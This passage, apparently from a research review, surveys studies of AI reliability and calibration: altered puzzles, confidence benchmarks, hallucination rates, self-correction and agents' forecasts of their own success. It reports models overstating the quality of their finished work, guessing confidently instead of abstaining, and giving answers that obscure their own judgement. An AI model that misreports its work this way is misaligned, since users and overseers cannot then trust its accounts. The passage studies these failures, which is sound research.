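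### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Models also fail on easy questions that contain no pictures. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to say whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

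The chameleons can't all become one colour. The three counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, which shifts all three remainders in the same way, so they stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, two counts would be zero and have the same remainder.

The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it only went through the remainder argument from the famous version and found no contradiction. It didn't describe the simple pairing.

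All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% on the originals to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. OpenAI's o3 fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%. To test whether the models couldn't do the logic or were misled by the resemblance to the original puzzles, the researchers rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with new settings. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from 55% to 66%.

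The improvement shows that the familiar wording caused some of the errors, but not all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored below the 72% it had reached on the originals of the same 64 puzzles, and most other models also stayed below their original scores. The rewritten puzzles may have been less clear, or the models may have overcomplicated them.

These models are now more than a year old, but the habit has not disappeared. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail that had changed. Perception errors accounted for a much larger share. The exam contains few riddles, though, so the 8% figure doesn't show how a current model would do on a set of 97 riddles.

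### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues say the questions in Humanity's First Exam were selected to expose blind spots. They accept the main objection to the exam, which is that this selection may make models look worse than they are on everyday questions. A model that gets 2% of the exam wrong may get a much smaller share of everyday questions of the same sort wrong.

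The filter could easily have let in questions that models nearly always get right. If five models each answer a question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Choosing questions this way picks up bad luck as well as real weakness, and it makes the models used as the filter look worse than they are.

Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so no question was collected because one of those 16 happened to get it wrong. They still fail some of the questions consistently, which shows that the weaknesses last beyond one generation of models. The exam isn't fully independent of the tested models, because their answers informed the final audit and the choice of which variants to drop. New models also probably inherit some weaknesses from older ones, so the questions remain harder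 for AI than a random sample would be.

Possibly confusing questions, which some people also failed, don't explain the gap between models' success at least once and their success on all 16 attempts. In 86 of the 136 families, all four people solved the seed question. On those families alone, the gap ranges from 7.0 to 80.6 percentage points across the models, almost the same as on the whole exam (7.6 to 80.1).

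The exam shows that models consistently fail some questions that most people can solve in a minute, but not that people are more reliable than the best models. People got 90.8% of the seed questions right on a single try, while the top five models got 96% to 98% of all the prompts right. If human errors were independent, a person would get all 16 attempts right only 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people's errors are likely to cluster too, but nobody measured it. Each person answered a seed question once and never saw the variants.

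It also shows fast improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that played no part in choosing the questions, was right on all 16 attempts for 54.2% of families, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores on other tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which a model won the first level of a game with a wrong idea of the rules and then carried that idea into the next level. Those runs scored 2.04% and 0.15% on their individual games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the later model.

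Google launched its exam with a three-week contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Adding tasks that models newly fail will keep such a test difficult, but it will also make it harder to tell from the scores whether models are making fewer mistakes overall, since the questions will change along with the models.

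## Tests of how sure models say they are

Humanity's First Exam records whether each answer is right, but not how sure the model was of it. Users need to know both, because low confidence is a reason to check an answer. Several research groups have now scored models' confidence along with their answers, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

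Researchers can simply ask a model to give an answer and a probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right. This works with every model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may reflect how people usually write about confidence more than the chance that this answer is right.

Before a language model picks its next piece of text (a token), it computes a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the token probability of the letter B can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well with free-form answers, because equivalent phrasings such as "the Moon" and "Earth's moon" split the probability between them. Outsiders also often cannot see these probabilities for commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

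Without such access, researchers can ask the model the same question several times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported an early and fairly hopeful result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models judge whether their own answers were true, and called the resulting probability P(True). Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) summarize the finding by saying that models can "sometimes" evaluate their own answers. Their paper, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compares three signals on the same 100 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a confidence with its answer, gave a P(True) for that answer when asked again, and then answered the question three more times.

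To compare the signals, Meyer and colleagues paired each right answer with each wrong one and computed how often the right one had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The confidence number given with the answer scored 95.6% for DeepSeek and 93.7% for Sonnet, and P(True) scored 92.0% and 95.9%. Agreement scored only 76.5% and 79.0%, partly because three extra attempts allow only four levels of agreement and partly because models repeat their mistakes. On four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra attempts agreed with the wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra similarly failed the same few prompts of the Google exam every time. Each model made so few errors that the small differences between the number given with the answer and P(True) are weak evidence that either signal is better.

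All these methods apply to an answer the model has already given. Asking an agent to forecast whether it will complete a task measures something different.

### Scoring the numbers

Suppose a model gives n answers. Write pᵢ for the confidence in answer i, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and yᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

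and lower is better. The calibration gap leaves out the square:

G = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

This equals average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in G. Expected calibration error prevents some of this by first sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%. If bin b holds n_b answers,

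ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|

The result depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between bins.

A hypothetical example shows how the three measures differ. Four models answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right, so all four are 80% accurate.

| Confidence the model gives | Calibration gap | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
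| 100% for all ten answers | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% for all ten answers | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 80% for all ten answers | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% for the eight right, 40% for the two wrong | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The model that always gives 30% is accurate but very badly calibrated. The model that always gives 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the two errors. The last model's confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones, but its expected calibration error is worse than that of the model that always gives 80%, because all its answers at 90% were right and all its answers at 40% were wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn about this weakness of expected calibration error in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

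The Brier score rewards the last model because it measures both properties at once. For a model with accuracy a that gives the same confidence c to everything,

B = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The second term is the penalty for bad calibration, and it disappears when c equals a. The first term remains, and at 80% accuracy it is 0.16. A model can score below that only by giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers also trust the Brier score to reward honesty because of this formula. If an answer has a chance a of being right, the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence is exactly a.

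Models often give the same or nearly the same confidence for every answer. When Wang and colleagues drew ten answers per question from three small open models, fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 50%. Wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Models that are highly confident in every answer are most overconfident on hard questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models showed both low accuracy and poor calibration on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The two failures are connected, because a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer overestimates its accuracy by 70 points if it gets 10% right, but by only 12 points if it gets 68% right.

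The second figure is close to the present level of accuracy. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Rising accuracy can therefore make models look better calibrated even if they have not become better at judging their own answers. To demonstrate a real improvement, researchers would have to show that confidence had fallen on the questions that models still get wrong.

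### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a test designed to score confidence directly. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- Precise calculation, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.
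- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each question has four options. In the prompt, the team asks for a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess. The team ran 15 models three times each. The baseline is the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random and always gives 25% confidence, which is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the baseline.

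The random-guessing baseline is a peculiar standard for judging the models. A guesser who knows that three in four answers will be wrong can easily score well on confidence, but this is harder when accuracy is nearer 50%. The last column of the table uses the formula for constant confidence to show the score each model would have had if it had stated its own average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

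| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored below the guessing baseline, but its confidence still carried some information about whether its answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by giving 69% confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a constant confidence, because nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and many of the high ones were for wrong answers. Of the two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from answering correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained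 more from giving lower confidence when it was likely to be wrong.

A quarter of the benchmark's questions are designed to be unknowable, and a model that recognises the type can give 25% confidence without examining its own answer. The benchmark therefore rewards recognising kinds of questions as well as noticing individual errors. The stronger models guessed right on unknowable questions far more often than one time in four, so their 25% was too low. Perhaps some of the wrong options were less plausible than ffrench-Constant and colleagues intended.

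The human baseline comes from one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105. Two models beat it by 0.002, which is less than either model's score varied between runs. The paper gives the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%, but the scores in the four equal categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%. The baseline is therefore approximate, and one person's result can't show how people in general would do.

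GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). All 15 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so their ranking is not much of a guide to current models, though the large spread between models of the same period is still informative.

### Wrong answers from agents reading documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to office work than multiple-choice questions are. The agents got a folder of invented financial documents, search tools and 41 questions, some of which required linking facts from several files. One question asked whether a fund could add to a holding, which depended on which version of the fund's rules was in force on a certain date. Models from six companies answered each question three times with only the relevant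 documents in the folder, and three times with those documents buried among others. Each time, they had to give an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had relied on.

When the evidence was buried, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence. That confidence was 80 or more in 120 cases (72%) and below 50 in only 15. No model declined to answer, but the required format didn't treat declining as a valid result.

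The 72% figure does not by itself show overconfidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers, about 100 of them will be wrong, and all of those wrong answers will have high confidence. The test for overconfidence is how many of the confident answers were wrong. Sánchez reports this too, and the results show that GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly overconfident and Claude Fable 5 only mildly so. Without the distracting documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, and 82.9% were right. Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 94.5, and 94.8% were right. When the evidence was buried among distracting documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.4, and 81.4% were right. Fable 5's had an average of 93.5, and 88.9% were right.

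Faulty marking accounts for part of the 72%. The grading program searched the model's text for the expected answer and rejected some correct answers written in a form the key didn't list, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more fell to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that there are a substantial number of confident wrong answers under every scoring, but that their exact share depends on the scoring used.

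Meyer and colleagues ran into the same problem with their trivia questions. They read every answer that the automatic marking had rejected and found that four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 were correct. One answer key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors's Grand Slam title count as ten, and the model had correctly answered eight. A confident correct answer looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong, so even a few bad keys can distort the result when a model makes few real errors.

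### Guessing a writer's age

In October 2026, Lee's *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reported much worse results from a single judgement task. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match each text to its writer's age and sex and give a confidence level for each match. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, hedged style, while the 45-year-old had joked about ice hockey tickets.

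The table shows the results for the version of the prompt that gave no hint about where the texts came from. Random matching would be right a third of the time. The last column is the correlation between confidence and correctness across that version and three others with different instructions. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and this one would be clearly positive if confidence were a useful guide to correctness.

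| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

For five of the six models, confidence did not help identify which matches were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, while Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved like the hypothetical model that always gives 80%. Its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was about as confident in wrong matches as in right ones. Claude Fable 5 had the only significant positive correlation, but it was weak, and the model was underconfident by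 27 points.

Lee chose the texts because they defy expectations about age and style, so a judge who relies on those expectations will be most confident when wrong. That probably explains the negative correlations. People might make the same mistake, but the study did not compare the models with people. The models read the texts repeatedly, but there were only three texts, and each model's confidence varied little, which limits how strong any correlation could be. Lee presents the work as a case study of a mechanism and does not estimate how often the mechanism operates elsewhere.

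### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question asks for a short, exact fact that an expert would know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a).

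The firm's "hallucination rate" is

i / (p + i + a)

The rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial one. People easily misread it as the share of all answers that are false, which is usually much lower.

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, it put the rate at 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Yet GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the same questions, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

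A model can answer more questions correctly and still have a higher rate, partly because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 100 wrong and declines 400. Its rate is 100/500, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 250 of the questions it declined, it still gets 100 wrong, but its rate doubles to 100/250, or 40%.

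The other part of the explanation is that models guess more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the accuracy and hallucination rate of two models in September, and the other columns here are calculated from those figures.

| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 | 51% |

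GPT-6 Astra gave 130 more right answers than Argon and 114 more wrong ones. If it had given only 75 wrong answers, as Argon did, its rate would have been 75/370, or 20%. So its greater knowledge accounts for about 5 of the 36 points between the two rates, and its greater tendency to guess accounts for the rest. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The firm's overall index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Argon.

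Under that index's scoring, a well-calibrated model can still have a high hallucination rate. An answer with a chance q of being right adds q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 to the expected score, which is positive whenever q is above one half. A perfectly calibrated model that was 60% sure of every answer would therefore maximize its expected score by answering everything. It would get 40% wrong and never abstain, so its hallucination rate would be 100%. The instruction to answer only when "confident" doesn't specify a threshold, so some of the difference between companies may come from their models using different thresholds.

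Conversely, a model can get a very low rate by rarely giving a definite answer. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

Models can guess less without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, GPT-5 had a rate of 81%. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

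Small changes in the latest rates may be due to a revision of the test. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. Argon's rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one, while most models' overall scores hardly changed. The difference between 4% and 59% is far too large for the revision to explain.

### Why the studies disagree

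The same model can be overconfident on one task and not on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 16 points above its accuracy when it answered from documents, but within a point of its accuracy when it guessed writers' ages. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents and very underconfident about the ages. Lee argues that average confidence depends mostly on the model and has little to do with the individual answer. The age results fit that claim, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence fell from 98% on the documents to 64% on the ages, so the kind of task matters too.

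Models get more signs that they may be wrong on some types of question than on others. A model that lacks a trivia fact may produce weak and inconsistent candidate answers, and its confidence can reflect that. An agent that has missed a document may have a complete and coherent case for the wrong answer and no sign that a file is missing. In the age task, the misleading style makes the wrong match look better than the right one. These differences would explain why confidence was such a good guide to correctness on Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions and such a poor one on Lee's three texts, although no study has tested all these question types on the same models with the same prompt.

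The wording of the request has a smaller effect. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again, once as the probability of being right and once as the probability of being wrong. The stated confidence shifted by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers moved from one side of 80% to the other. A company that sends every answer below 80% to a human reviewer would therefore review different answers depending on how it phrased the question. Shifts of this size can change the order of models with similar scores, but they are too small to account for the difference between a 64 and a 98.

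Models differ even when the questions and the wording are identical. On AA-Omniscience, Google's newest models differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On ConfidenceBench, the widest gap is between two Google models of the same generation, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite. Size may explain part of that gap, since the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score in every family ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested. In Lee's study, DeepSeek V4, one of the newer models, was as overconfident as GPT-4o from 2024, while OpenAI's later model had confidence that matched its accuracy. Progress seems to depend on whether a developer trains its models to report their confidence accurately, and some common training methods reward confident guessing.

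## Experiments on whether models notice their own errors

An agent that works on a task for an hour could predict before starting that it will fail, notice a mistake while working, or find the mistake when it checks the finished result. A model can be good at one of these and bad at the others. A good prediction lets a user give the task to someone else before any time is lost, while a good final check only stops bad work from being used.

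### Predicting failure before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks in separate runs. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they did solve. The researchers turned reasoning off for this test because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chances.

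They also tested whether failure teaches models to be more careful. A model received nine contract offers in a row, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code, and it saw how its accepted contracts had turned out. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. All the models remained overconfident. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The models' choices were broadly consistent with the probabilities they gave, so they lost money because their estimates were too high.

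*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 harder tasks, which on average required changes to about four files of an existing program. For each attempt, fresh copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the original code, another saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and a third was told to look for bugs in the patch before estimating. The first and last columns of estimates are calculated from the average overconfidence reported in the paper.

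| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Estimate from the finished patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Giving every task a 50% chance would result in a Brier score of 0.25. All nine sets of estimates were worse, with scores between 0.26 and 0.77.

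Models become less confident on harder tasks, but not by enough. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started tasks on a computer's command line. The average estimate exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its estimates, but by less than its success rate fell.

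### Noticing an error during the work

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repair tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every use of a tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they would solve, but also gained it slowly on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

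Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates fell during the work, but the drop was no more useful as a warning. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. When a copy of Claude saw the finished patches, its estimates averaged 61%. The prompts differed, and the one for unfinished work mentioned signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Still, a 44-point swing suggests that the estimates depend heavily on whether the work looks complete.

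*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found a little better pattern in eight models tested as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The models initially predicted almost complete success. Their predictions moved closer to the true outcome as they worked, but generally remained too optimistic.

A forecast of overall success does not show whether a model can spot a particular mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the model's own answer already contains the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the error and the model replies to it. Tsui defines the blind spot as

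1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models could correct the errors, since they did so for users. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models mostly lacked a prompt to look again.

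Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and after an inserted error, several of them most often continued, unprompted, with a word like "Wait". This is probably the clearest improvement in error-finding from reasoning training. The training may strengthen a habit that was already there, since *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary open models often repair errors that researchers insert into their reasoning.

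Inserted errors are not typical, though, because many are mistakes the model would never have made. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and presented them to the models as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, but they may not have known the right answers to the rest. Tsui acknowledges that the design also can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting fresh in a new message.

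A model's written reasoning can contain signs of an error that the model does not catch. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, built a detector that looks for patterns such as repetitive checking in models' work on logic problems. It flagged 80% of the wrong solutions from one small model, Llama 3 8B, before the final answer, but only 36% of those from the larger Llama 3 70B.

### Judging finished work

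Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models each of the four options for multiple-choice questions, once as if it were the model's own earlier answer and once as part of the user's message. They then asked the models how likely the option was to be right. Average confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer when models gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the increases were 11 and 22 points.

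This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models were mainly trying to please users. It also suggests an easy remedy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence improves calibration. However, three of every four options in the main test were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence overall would have helped. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and questions without options, so it does not depend on the multiple-choice format.

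The fresh copies of the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had given no earlier answer that could bias them, but they still overestimated how often the finished patches worked by 34 to 55 points. They were also little better than chance at telling good patches from bad. On the pairwise measure that Meyer and colleagues used for trivia questions, where chance is 50%, the copies' estimates scored 51% to 58%, depending on the model, compared with 53% to 64% for estimates made before the work started. With only 100 tasks, this difference is not statistically significant, but seeing the finished code clearly didn't improve the estimates by much.

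Asking the model to look for bugs worked better. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier. A copy of the model that only judged the patch gave it an 85% chance of being right. A copy that looked for bugs found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. For Claude, looking for bugs lowered the average estimate by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, a difference that is promising but could be chance. For GPT, the estimate fell by about the same amount on both, so subtracting a fixed number from its estimates would have worked as well.

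Newer models misjudge their own work in different directions. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated how their finished programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes expecting a score in the mid-90s when the true one was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. But on one task Opus 5 expected about 70% and scored 14.5%, while Sol also expected about 70% and scored 7%.

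Models also underestimate how much worse their work will do on cases they haven't seen. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, agents develop their work on one set of cases and are graded on a hidden set. Each model later read the log of its run and forecast both scores. When the hidden cases were deliberately different from the development cases, the models predicted a drop in score only 27% as large as the actual one, even though they had been told in the prompt that the two sets differed.

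### Correcting an answer on a second pass

The simplest way to use a model's judgement of its own work is to ask it to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually lowered accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

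Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the trade-off. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − A) × R − A × H

A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 initially answered 79.5% of school mathematics questions correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 48.1% of the wrong ones but made 4.2% of the right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 92% would gain nothing, and one that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points. So as models become more accurate, reviewing their answers lowers their accuracy unless they also become much better at leaving right answers alone.

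Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three tasks each, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations. Reasoning models make many of their corrections before they give a first answer, which may leave less for a review to fix. The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of 1,319 answers right at first and 1,216 after revision, because it corrected 27 wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong. Zhang's token limit cut off many of its attempts, so it might do better with a higher limit. None of the 29 is among the leading models of 2026, but the results still give no reason to expect that asking a strong model "are you sure?" will improve its answers. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test or a rejected step in a Lean proof, gives the model information that a review alone does not.

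### When the judgement is right but the answer hides it

Sometimes a model gives the right judgement when asked directly but obscures it in an ordinary answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether 40 research questions had already been studied. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept those papers out of the search results. Each model first gave an ordinary answer to a researcher's request, then had to answer yes or no in a new session with the same search results.

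GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, a gap of 90 points. The gap for the other five models was between 30 and 62 points. All 40 questions were unstudied, so a model that always said "unstudied" would have been right every time, and the 98% alone is little evidence that Astra can tell studied questions from unstudied ones. But in another test that included questions with published answers, Astra's judgements were 96% accurate, with the studied and unstudied questions weighted equally.

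In their ordinary answers, the models seldom claimed that someone had already studied the question. More often they acknowledged that it was open but said that an earlier paper had come close to answering it. Of 43 such claims about cited papers, 34 were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

Zyskind then built new answers from a fixed template that states the model's separate judgement first, then uses its separate checks to explain what the closest paper leaves open. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Because the template always states the judgement, the increase mainly shows that Astra had a usable judgement to state. Telling the models to begin with their judgement helped much less. When all six models received the same papers, this instruction raised the share of plain answers only from 52% to 63%, because the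 rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered.

The experiment shows that Astra could recognise the questions as open when asked directly, but not that it had already done so when it wrote its ordinary answers. AI models also did the classifying, and a researcher might welcome some caution about closely related work. Better models may not solve the problem by themselves. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but tended to have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.81).

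### How much a second check can gain

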